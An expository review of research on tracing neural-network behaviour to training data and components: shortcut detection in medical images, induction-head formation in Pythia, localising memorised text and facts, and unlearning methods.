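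Grouping heatmaps has a similar weakness. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps so that a person can look for suspicious patterns. It worked reliably only when the shortcut was simple, such as the brightness of the background. On one set of tissue images from two hospitals, the shortcut was a difference in colour, but SpRAy picked out a black bar that appeared in a few images. Even the successful results took extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have reproduced them.

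Other recent methods narrow the search, but the user still needs a suspicion to start from. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares the audited model's heatmaps with those of two other models, one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex and one trained for the original task on roughly balanced data. Regions highlighted by both the audited model and the attribute model, after allowing for the balanced model, suggest a shortcut. The method found several such patterns in each dataset, including a chest X-ray dataset. The user must name the attribute but doesn't need to know where it shows up in the image.

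A suspected shortcut can be tested in at least two ways. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) argues that a heatmap is only a measurement, and that an explanation should predict what the model does. It proposes giving a written explanation to a vision-language model, which scores image patches by how well they match it, and comparing those scores with the original model's output. *RoentMod* (2025) instead edits chest X-rays to test which changes affect a model's findings. Both methods could show that a shortcut suggested by a heatmap is a false alarm.

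Better validation data can show that a model is failing before anyone knows why. Delzer and Bender trained a model on the tissue images with 98% of each class coming from one hospital. It scored 99% on validation images with the same imbalance, but only 55% on a test set that balanced hospitals and classes, barely better than guessing. The balanced test exposed the failure without attribution, although the score alone does not identify colour as the cause.

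Such data are scarce in medicine. The validation set in that experiment had only two images from each under-represented group, so accuracy within a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender found that this made the set unreliable for choosing between corrected models. Images from a new hospital would help only if the shortcut fails there. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images, although human experts could see no sign of it. If a cue like that correlates with the diagnosis at both the original and the new hospital, a model can rely on it and still perform well on the new images.

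## Induction heads and the training text that speeds their formation

To find which training data produced a component of a language model, researchers can make the component's behaviour the target of data attribution. They don't know this data in advance, unlike when they plant a tag in a set of X-rays and know which images taught the model the shortcut. The best-studied case is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. After the text A B C A B, it makes C more likely as the next token (a word or part of a word).

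Two heads do this in sequence. A previous-token head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it. An induction head in a later layer attends to an earlier position whose record matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. Here the current token is B and the matching position holds C, so the head promotes C.

Barez and colleagues recount that this ability appears abruptly. In models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, it developed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Ablating an induction head in the finished model shows only that the model needs the head. To find out what made the head form, a researcher has to change the training.

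### Influence on a head instead of a prediction

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, choose a unit inside the model, define a function $f$ that measures its behaviour, and compute each training example's influence on $f$:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{MDA}}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} f(\theta)^\top \, H_h^{-1} \, \nabla_{\theta_h} L(z, \theta)$$

Here $\theta_h$ is the head's parameters, and $H_h$ is the Hessian of the training loss with respect to those parameters alone. The ordinary influence function uses the loss on a test example instead of $f$ and differentiates with respect to every parameter in the model. Since $f$ measures how well the head works, a positive score means extra weight on $z$ should strengthen the head.

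Restricting the parameters to this head reduces the computation, but the formula then describes a model in which only this head can learn. An ordinary influence function lets the rest of the network adjust too.

For induction heads, Chen and colleagues feed the model random tokens in repeating sequences, so that knowledge of real words is no help. At each position $t$, the correct token $y_t$ is the one that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. The function adds up how strongly the head's output $r_t$ promotes it:

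$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_t \langle r_t, u_{y_t} \rangle$$

$M$ is the number of sequences, and $u_{y_t}$ is the vector the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for token $y_t$. For previous-token heads, $f$ is the average attention from the head to the preceding token.

### Deleting and repeating the top examples

Chen and colleagues tested the scores on Pythia, a family of open language models with public training data. They retrained the four smallest models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, and located the window in which the heads formed. In the 14-million-parameter model, they scored all 1,024,000 examples from steps 1,000 to 1,999. They then took the highest-scoring examples, about a tenth of the window, and either blocked them from updating the model or inserted extra copies.

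To track each head, they measured its average attention to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. Deleting the top examples delayed or weakened the heads at all four sizes, while repeating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or repeating the same number of random examples had little effect. The random comparison controls for the added training, since 100,000 extra examples amount to about 98 more steps.

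A head can attend to the right place without affecting the output. Chen and colleagues therefore also ablated the head in the smallest model throughout training and measured how far the correct token's score fell on a copying task. The edited runs ranked in the same order on this measure as on the attention measure. Data and component attribution agree strongly here, because the influence ranking predicted how retraining would change the ablation's effect, and that prediction could have failed.

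Most of the top examples are highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX, program code, database rows and nonsense strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". But repetition does not fully explain the ranking. Chen and colleagues built a comparison set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, matched for subject area and unpredictability, and it sped up the heads' formation less than the top-ranked examples did. The top examples for one induction head also overlapped heavily with those for others, and using them to edit the training data changed the other induction heads too. The top-ranked examples seem to promote copying in general.

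For two larger models, OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, the top-ranked examples had looser patterns, such as alphabetical word lists and tables of monthly figures. Retraining at that scale was too expensive, so those rankings remain untested.

Chen and colleagues then used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to extract templates from the top 2,000 examples for the smallest Pythia model and write programs that generate new text from them. Adding this synthetic text during training raised the head scores at every size:

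| Head score | 14M model | 31M model | 70M model | 160M model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without synthetic text | 0.432 | 0.472 | 0.304 | 0.508 |
| With synthetic text | 0.485 | 0.523 | 0.352 | 0.558 |
| Increase | 12.3% | 10.8% | 15.8% | 9.8% |

Templates from the 160-million-parameter model's own top examples raised its score by only 2.6%. The figures have no error ranges, so it is unclear whether the smallest model really is the better source. They also come from the end of the formation window, when a head that started forming earlier would naturally be ahead, so the gains may not last. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the examples that most influenced a model in past training need not be the best ones to train it on next.

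### Did the heads improve in-context learning?

In-context learning improved when Chen and colleagues sped up the formation of induction heads and worsened when they delayed it. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50 tokens, so a more negative number means the model makes better use of context.

They call this causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that there could be hidden confounders. One may be the text itself, since repetitive documents could also improve in-context learning through other components. Ablating the induction heads in both the edited and unedited models would help distinguish these explanations. If the heads account for the whole effect, ablating them should largely remove the difference in in-context learning between the two models.

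*What Survives the Reset* (2026) compares a baseline trained from scratch with models that start from the body of a "donor" network trained on other text. With an English donor, the advantage in perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose to about 30% as the model formed induction heads before the baseline did. It shrank to about 4% after the baseline formed its own. A donor trained on artificial bracket sequences also gave an early advantage of about 15%, before any model had induction heads. Pretraining on structured data can therefore improve prediction without induction heads.

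### Setting the pace and being the cause

Some of Chen and colleagues' results seem to conflict. The top 10% of examples account for up to half of the total influence, yet the induction heads kept developing with 95% of the examples masked, and runs with deleted or repeated examples eventually reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues attribute the heads mainly to a "sparse subset" of examples in one passage but call the heads a collective product of the training data in another.

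The masking result is easier to reconcile. The masked examples were chosen at random, so the remaining 5% had the same mix of strongly and weakly influential examples. Averaging over fewer examples makes each update noisier but doesn't change its expected direction. The masking also covered only steps 1,400 to 1,500, after the head's rise had begun. The result therefore shows that the head can develop with few examples per step, but not that it can develop without the influential examples.

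The similar final scores are more informative. Chen and colleagues propose that signal accumulates steadily until the head forms. Influential examples arrive at an even rate throughout the window, so a sudden influx of them does not explain the sudden rise. Influential examples from the beginning or end of the window also worked better than random ones when inserted in the middle.

A toy model shows how a steady push can have this effect. Let $a$ be the strength of the previous-token head and $b$ the strength of the induction head, so that the strength of copying is $p = ab$. Suppose training minimises

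$$\frac{s}{2}(1 - ab)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$$

where $s$ is the push from repetitive text and $\lambda$ is the cost of using parameters for copying. If the two heads start out equally strong, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p\,\big[s(1 - p) - \lambda\big]$$

Each head is useful only if the other works, so copying improves very slowly while $p$ is small and then rapidly. In this example, $\lambda = 0.1$, the starting strength is 0.0001, and $s = 1$ for ordinary training. If the top tenth of examples supply half of $s$, deleting them throughout training reduces $s$ to 0.5, and repeating them once raises it to 1.5.

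| Training text | $s$ | Time to half of final strength | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples repeated | 1.5 | 3.3 | 0.93 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 5.1 | 0.90 |
| Top examples deleted | 0.5 | 11.2 | 0.80 |
| Nearly all repetition removed | 0.05 | never | 0 |

Deleting the top examples more than doubles the formation time but lowers the final strength by only about a tenth. Copying fails to develop only when $s$ falls below $\lambda$. In this model, the most influential examples mainly affect how quickly the circuit forms, while repetition across the whole training set determines whether it forms at all. A copying mechanism can draw on almost any text that repeats itself, whereas a memorised sequence may depend on a few particular documents.

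### Removing repetition wherever it occurs

Deleting a tenth of the documents cannot test the prediction in the last row of the table, because the remaining documents still contain repeated phrases. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, came closer to testing it by changing the weight of individual tokens throughout the training text. They chose the tokens using susceptibilities, which measure how a component responds to a small shift in the training data.

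Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, estimate susceptibilities without retraining. They vary the parameters of one component $C$ slightly and at random, favouring settings with low loss, while the rest of the model stays fixed. They then check whether the overall loss and the loss on a particular token rise and fall together:

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big)$$

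Here $\phi_C$ is the rise in overall loss caused by varying $C$, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on token $y$ after context $x$, and $L$ is the overall loss. The covariance gives the rate at which the expected value of $\phi_C$ would change if that token, in that context, became slightly more common in the training data. Replacing $\phi_C$ with the loss on a test example gives a Bayesian form of the influence function, so data attribution and susceptibilities are closely related.

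A value that is negative after the average is subtracted suggests that the component supports predicting that token, because changes that damage the component's overall performance also make the token less likely. A positive value suggests that the component suppresses the token. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) calls the set of values for all components the model's response profile.

Baker and colleagues computed these profiles for a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, then looked for the main patterns of variation. The largest was nearly the same for every head and seemed to reflect word boundaries. The second accounted for under 2% of the variation in each layer, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others and linked them to repeated sequences in the text. The separation held in four independently trained models.

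Earlier ablations had identified the same heads, but on individual tokens, susceptibilities barely correlated with the effect of ablating a head. Baker and colleagues take the weak correlation as a sign that susceptibilities provide new information. Noisy estimates would also correlate weakly, but noise alone would be unlikely to recover the circuit four times. The methods also differ, since ablation removes a head's whole output while a susceptibility describes small changes to its parameters.

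Wang and Murfet used this link in reverse. If a small data change $dh$ produces an internal change $d\mu = \chi\,dh$, the smallest data change that produces a desired internal change is

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger} d\mu$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is a generalised inverse of the matrix of susceptibilities. To strengthen or weaken the induction circuit, the formula prescribes changing the weight of tokens that continue a repeated sequence. Wang and Murfet gave strong examples of such tokens 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their usual weight in the training loss and trained four models at each setting.

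With a weight of zero, almost no induction heads formed. Weights of 2 and 4 made the heads form earlier and grow stronger, and models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one. Training stopped at about 20,000 steps, and in the original model, according to *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), the circuit formed during stages that ended at step 17,500. The zero-weight models might therefore have formed the heads with more training, but they were at least well behind. Changing the weight also altered the heads' responses to numbers and parts of words, so the effect was not perfectly targeted.

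Together with the Pythia experiments, these results suggest that induction heads need repeated sequences to form within a normal training run, but that these sequences don't have to come from any particular small set of documents. The experiments used different models, so a good next step would be to apply both kinds of deletion to the same model.

Training data can also determine which of two mechanisms develops. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to judge whether sequences of brackets were correctly nested. The training examples fitted two rules equally well, one that checks the nesting and one that only checks for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. On test sequences that distinguish the rules, a model that checks nesting scores near 1 and one that counts scores near 0. The average over 100 models was 0.310. When they added sequences that were almost nested, all 100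 models learned to count, and the average fell to 0.004. Adding sequences with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets raised the average to 0.497.

Both rules gave the added sequences the same labels, so the new data changed the mechanism even though it could not distinguish between the rules. A change in the pace of learning would not explain this result. But the theory was only partly successful. Wang and Murfet expected the second set of sequences to make the counting solution more complex, but in their measurements it mainly made the nesting solution simpler.

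### Text that acts through other heads

An induction head relies on the previous-token head upstream, so a document can help it indirectly by strengthening that earlier head. Chen and colleagues note that their score leaves out such effects because it is computed from only the chosen head's parameters. They could sum influence along the whole path, but they argue that the total would mix direct and indirect effects and add noise.

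Retraining includes both kinds of effect, because editing the data changes the whole model. So if a score and a retraining test disagree, the cause may be an upstream head rather than a poor estimate for the chosen one. Chen and colleagues have rankings for both previous-token heads and induction heads. Deleting only the examples that rank high for the previous-token head would show how much of the induction head's delay comes from upstream.

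Different heads can also do the same job at different times. In the 160-million-parameter model, one edited run lowered a head's induction score by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports larger changes during the ordinary training of three models with about a billion parameters. All three could copy repeated patterns early, but the heads that did the copying later changed. In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at formation had selectivity scores of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. A researcher who starts from the finished model's induction heads could miss the heads that first learned to copy.

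Where induction heads form also depends on the starting weights. In *What Survives the Reset*, three runs from scratch with different random seeds had no induction heads in common. Three runs that started from the same English donor had three in common, and their induction heads occupied only four locations in total. So the training text may make copying likely to develop without determining where in the model it develops.

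It may therefore be better to trace the function, rather than the head, to training data. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) moves in this direction by targeting a learned policy over SAE latents, which does not require knowing the circuit in advance. Other work computes training data's influence on concept directions.

### Concepts that survive the loss of their top images

An earlier experiment on images seems to contradict the Pythia results. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fitted probes for two concepts: snakes, and boundaries between finely detailed and smooth regions. They used TRAK, a gradient-based data attribution method, to rank the training images by their importance to each probe's predictions.

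Removing the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images and retraining the classifiers did not change the probes' accuracy, even when the probes used only a few neurons. Konz and colleagues conclude that a concept stays in the same place in the network and that its origin is spread across many images. The largest deletion removed about 8% of the training set, close to the share that delayed induction heads in Pythia.

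The results may differ because Konz and colleagues examined only finished networks, whereas Chen and colleagues followed the heads as they formed. The edited Pythia runs ended with similar scores, so comparing only the finished models would have shown little effect there too. Measuring the snake probe's accuracy during training would show whether the deleted images had sped up learning.

The probe test is also easier to pass than the test on heads. Konz and colleagues fitted a new probe to each retrained network using the original probe images, including any they had removed from the network's training data. The probe could therefore recognise snakes from general-purpose textures and shapes even if the network had seen few snakes. The deletion test covered only one layer, so it provides limited evidence about location. For the boundary concept, the validation set had just 20 images, too few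 to reveal small changes.

Nolting and colleagues refitted only the probe when they left out individual gorillas, so that test cannot show which images taught the network to represent sex. But the network already separated males from females before they fine-tuned it to recognise individual gorillas, so it must have learned to represent sex in earlier training. Fine-tuning on the gorilla photographs then changed the direction that encoded sex, especially in the last layer, where the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was only about 0.25.

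### What a finished model leaves out

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that explaining a model scientifically requires studying how it developed. They write that most research on components describes what a finished network computes and neglects why those computations arose. They consider induction heads a success because researchers followed the heads through training, then tested and refined the link to in-context learning. For example, later work found that a model relies less on these heads for a task once it has memorised the task.

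Neurons that respond selectively to one class of image are a cautionary example. They looked like natural units for explaining a network, but Leavitt and Morcos reported in 2021 that they harm performance. Ranadive and colleagues later traced them to an early phase of training and described them as left over from it. Someone who saw only the finished network could easily have thought they were important to how it works.

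An example's influence can also change during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to learn the properties of animals and plants. Early on, the example "dog" helped the network learn about sparrows because both are animals, but it became harmful when the network began to distinguish mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" showed the same reversal, and removing an example had the greatest effect during the period when its estimated influence peaked. A single influence score for the finished network would not show this reversal.

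Lee and colleagues add that the assumptions behind the classical influence function fail most clearly at checkpoints in the middle of training. Mechanistic Data Attribution uses such checkpoints and an approximate Hessian, so its retraining tests support its claims more than the derivation of the formula does.

Retraining can measure either of two effects that Biderman and colleagues distinguish: what an example would contribute if the data were reshuffled, and what it contributed to the actual run. Chen and colleagues kept Pythia's original data order and random seed, so their deletions measure the second. The lack of shared heads across seeds in *What Survives the Reset* suggests that the two effects could differ for an individual head, even if they agree for copying as a whole.

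The argument for studying training is strongest for questions about where a component came from, and weaker for questions about what it does now. Ablation can show that a selective neuron harms performance even if we know nothing about how it formed. But ablation cannot predict whether removing certain training documents would prevent the neuron from forming, delay it, or move its function elsewhere in the network.

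## Memorised text and facts located in neurons and layers

Research on induction heads starts with a component and looks for the training text that produced it, but with memorised text, researchers can start from the data and look for the component. When a model recites the MIT License word for word, the source is clear without an influence ranking, so the open question is which neurons store the text.

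*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) cites a common definition of memorisation, in which a model has memorised a training example if its prediction for that example changes significantly when the model is trained without it. In data attribution terms, the example has a large leave-one-out score for its own prediction.

### Planting a text and deleting one

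Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested five component attribution methods on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They considered only neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each text position separately and which earlier work had identified as a store of knowledge.

Their first benchmark plants a text in known neurons. They took 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older text. For each definition, they picked 0.1% or 1% of the neurons at random and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model could reproduce the definition. An attribution method then had to find those neurons.

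The second benchmark tests the deletion of text that a model memorised during pretraining. Chang and colleagues collected 505 sequences that each Pythia model could continue almost exactly for 48 tokens after seeing the first 32. They ablated the neurons that a method ranked highest for one sequence, then measured the model's accuracy on that sequence and on all the others.

Zero-out ablates one neuron at a time and records how much the loss on the text rises. A second method ranks neurons by the size of their activations, scaled by their output weights, and a third uses integrated gradients. The last two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from network pruning. Both learn a mask over all the neurons together, trained to switch off as many as possible while the model still reproduces the text. Hard Concrete also pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, because the test either keeps a neuron or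 removes it.

The table gives results for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Each method selected 0.5% of the neurons in each layer, and the planted text occupied 0.1%.

| Method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target text (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorised texts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 86.7% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 73.9% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Activation size | 52.5% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
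| Integrated gradients | 30.2% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Zero-out | 26.6% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Every method did far better than chance, and the pruning methods did best on both benchmarks. Chang and colleagues think pruning did best because it considers many neurons jointly. Zero-out measures each neuron's individual effect exactly but was among the weakest methods, so individual effects predict poorly what happens when many neurons are removed together. Chang and colleagues also report that the two benchmarks rank the methods in the same order. That holds for the pruning methods, but in this model activation size found more planted neurons than integrated gradients and erased less text.

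The methods were less successful at finding neurons specific to one text. Hard Concrete erased the most but also did the most damage to other memorised texts. Part of that damage comes from erasing more, so it is fairer to compare the methods when they erase a similar amount of the target. With only 0.1% of neurons, Hard Concrete lowered the target's score by 29.0 points, about the same as integrated gradients with 0.5%, but it lowered the other texts' scores by 3.7 points against 2.1. In a similar comparison in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Hard Concrete did less damage to the other texts, at 3.8 points against 4.9, so neither method is consistently more specific.

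In GPT-2 XL, ablating the neurons for one memorised text often harmed recall of related texts. Ablating those for one mailing address harmed recall of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected one another. The method may have failed to separate neighbouring neurons, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts. Chang and colleagues found web pages that list famous quotations from different works together, which could explain shared neurons. Retraining a small model without such pages would test this explanation. If the pages are the cause, ablating the neurons for one quotation should then do less harm to recall of the others.

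The memorised text was also spread across layers. Chang and colleagues used integrated gradients to choose about 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, either from 47 layers or from a single layer, and ablated them. Ablating neurons across the 47 layers erased more of the target text than ablating them in any single layer, except for one near the input, where ablation also damaged the other memorised texts.

### Mislabelled images

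An image with a random wrong label shows memorisation even more clearly, because a model can learn that label only by memorising it. Maini and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the images in three standard datasets and trained classifiers to fit nearly all the labels. Earlier work had suggested that memorisation happens in the last few layers.

To test this, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the rest of the network, and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The layer was retrained without those images, so the other layers must already have contained the information needed to produce those labels. A failure to recover the wrong labels would prove less, since retraining might have reached a different solution.

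Maini and colleagues then removed neurons (whole channels in convolutional layers) one by one, always choosing the one that mattered most to a given image and least to the rest of the training set, until the prediction for that image changed. This took an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The critical neurons were scattered over several layers, and their distribution was similar for both kinds of image.

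They conclude that a few neurons in different layers store each memorised label. The low count is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it includes only the neurons that the wrong prediction requires, and others may also contribute. A picture of a cat labelled "truck" still looks like a cat, so the rest of the network presumably favours "cat", and a small disturbance may be enough to change the prediction.

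### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Unlike a memorised text, a fact may appear in many documents in different words. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is the restoring form of activation patching. They add noise to the words "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore one internal state from the clean run. The tracing effect is the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle".

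Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Around that position, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues infer that the middle feed-forward layers look up properties of the subject, and that attention later carries them to the end of the prompt. They also propose that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

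To test the idea, they developed an editing method called ROME, which treats a feed-forward layer's output matrix $W$ as a memory. A vector $k_*$ that represents the subject retrieves a vector that represents its properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" and changes the matrix to

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

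Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. $C$ summarises the vectors that other text produces at this point in the network, and its inverse keeps the edit small in directions common to many other subjects. The inverse Hessian has the same role in an influence function, and for a linear memory fitted by least squares, $C$ is the Hessian up to a constant. ROME changed facts successfully, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the middle layers store them.

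In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether tracing predicts where an edit will work for a particular fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that ROME and its successor, MEMIT, normally edit. For each fact, Hase and colleagues ran ROME at nine layers and compared its success at each layer with the tracing effect there.

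The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero.

ROME alone may be a weak test of tracing because it worked well almost everywhere. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably separates the last layer from the others. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the edit had to produce the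 right answer from a noised prompt, the goal closest to what tracing itself measures.

### Why an edit can work where the fact is not stored

Tracing measures where information about the answer passes during recall, while an edit tests where a change in the weights can alter the answer. Suppose that three layers each add to Seattle's lead over Paris, and that the model names whichever city is ahead. With invented numbers:

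| Layer | Contribution to Seattle's lead | Lead after ablating the layer | Lead after an edit there adds 10 for Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | −4 |

Tracing and ablation both identify layer 2. The edit works equally well in all three layers because it outweighs Seattle's lead of 6 without removing it. An edit designed to erase the fact can also outweigh it from any layer, which would explain why tracing failed to predict erasure too. Chang and colleagues chose ablation for their deletion benchmark for a related reason. Switching neurons off gives little freedom to change the model, so it should succeed only if the method has found the right neurons.

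Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit a difficulty that the three-layer example leaves out. Later layers in a real network depend on the output of earlier ones, so it should matter where new information enters.

Hase and colleagues' result undermines the use of successful edits to prove where a fact is stored, because on their main measure ROME also succeeded far outside the middle layers. The result does not refute causal tracing. Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with revealing the role of the last subject token, and ROME works better on average when it edits that token's representation. The result is also consistent with Meng and colleagues' proposal that the middle layers are interchangeable.

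Another reply is that the answer depends on the kind of knowledge. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (Bahador, 2025) concludes that definitions are stored in one place and associations in many, but its evidence doesn't support this. Bahador patched a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on medical abstracts. Restoring the final output layer recovered 100% of the model's preference for a correct definition, while restoring an early feed-forward layer recovered 56% for a question about an association. However, the final layer's output is the prediction itself, so restoring it would recover the full preference for any question. Each figure also comes from a single example.

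### Erasing information instead of outweighing it

The difference between removing information and outweighing it matters most in unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces certain information. Unlearning is used in place of retraining without the relevant documents because it takes less compute, so methods that first locate the information use component attribution to imitate a data intervention. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such method, by Guo and colleagues, which uses probes or a form of patching to find where the model looks up a fact, then fine-tunes only those parts. Probes are riskier than patching for this purpose because they can find information that the model encodes but doesn't use.

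Evidence against this approach resembles the result on editing. *SoK* (2025), another survey of unlearning, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions of a model worked as well as changing regions selected by localisation. But if those experiments judged success by the model's answers, a change that offset the stored information without removing it would also have passed.

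Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built models in which they could also check the weights. They took the personal details of 1,200 fictional people from an existing synthetic dataset, split the people into six groups and trained each group's details into its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Training on ordinary text could update every weight. They then applied unlearning methods to three of the groups and measured whether the changes fell on the right weights. Comparing the changes with an attribution method's output would have shown only whether the two methods agree.

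The measure is an AUC, the probability that a random weight from the planted set shows more sign of unlearning than a random weight outside it. For email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, barely above chance. Yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as any method tested. An oracle that could change only the planted weights scored 0.915, which is high by construction.

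Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people's details and then asked 200 times for the erased ones. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which first select parts of the network, leaked many email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. This fits the three-layer example if fine-tuning removed the counterweight and left the original information in place. For phone numbers and driver's licences, though, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did. The oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so location may not explain the whole difference on email addresses. Applying the oracle's objective to an equal number of randomly chosen weights would isolate the effect of location.

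The tasks were very different, which may explain why Boglioni and colleagues found poor precision while Chang and colleagues succeeded at finding planted neurons. Chang and colleagues planted one sentence per model in whole neurons and froze everything else, while Boglioni and colleagues scattered many people's details over individual weights that training on ordinary text also updated. Boglioni and colleagues also tested complete unlearning methods, none of which used the pruning techniques that did best for Chang and colleagues. A natural memory may be easier to find than details scattered at random, or, as Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge, it may be so spread out that no small set of weights contains it.

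More recent work treats location as only one part of the problem. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) uses location as one input in choosing which weights to update, and considers whether that choice should change later. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) examines how much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with knowledge the model should keep. With the data and three unlearning algorithms held fixed, models in which the two were more separate consistently forgot more for the same amount of collateral damage.

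### Reserving neurons before training

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found that this overlap depends on the text. They trained small models on 20,000 simple children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. In a second version, the repeated stories had random strings of tokens attached. Using integrated gradients, they found neurons whose removal erased the random strings with little other damage. For the repeated stories without random strings, removing neurons was less effective and reduced general ability more.

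They argue that training causes the overlap. In a simplified linear model, they prove that gradient descent doesn't converge to a solution that stores memorised text separately, because gradient descent favours small weights, and reusing existing language features requires less change. If larger models behave the same way, better attribution alone will not separate a memorised story from the ability to write one.

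Maini and colleagues instead decided in advance where a model trained on images would store memorised data, using a method called example-tied dropout. Some neurons are active for every image during training, and each image also activates a small set of its own. The shared neurons can learn what images have in common, and the image-specific neurons can store exceptions. After training, the researchers switch the image-specific neurons off.

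| Dataset | Mislabelled images given their wrong label, before → after | Correctly labelled training images, before → after | Test accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Removing the neurons made the CIFAR-10 model misclassify some images that were supposedly labelled correctly. Most of these were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset, which fits the idea that the removed neurons held exceptions.

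For language models, Ghosal and colleagues first tried a stricter division in which repeated text could update only the reserved neurons and other text could update only the remaining neurons. This made the model worse at predicting new text, partly because the remaining neurons learned nothing from the repeated text. Removing the reserved neurons made it worse still, because the two groups had come to depend on each other during training. Controlling which data updates a neuron therefore does not make the neuron safe to remove.

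Their solution, the memorisation sink, is closer to example-tied dropout. Every text updates the shared neurons, and each repeated text also activates its own reserved set. Between repetitions, other texts tend to overwrite what the shared neurons have memorised, but the reserved neurons are inactive and so retain what they learned. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. With standard training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Removing the sinks closed more than half of that gap, and the model still did as well on validation text as one trained the standard way. The shared neurons had probably memorised some of the stories too, since much of the gap remained. The method also needs a label that identifies each repeated text, although it tolerated errors in up to 10% of labels.

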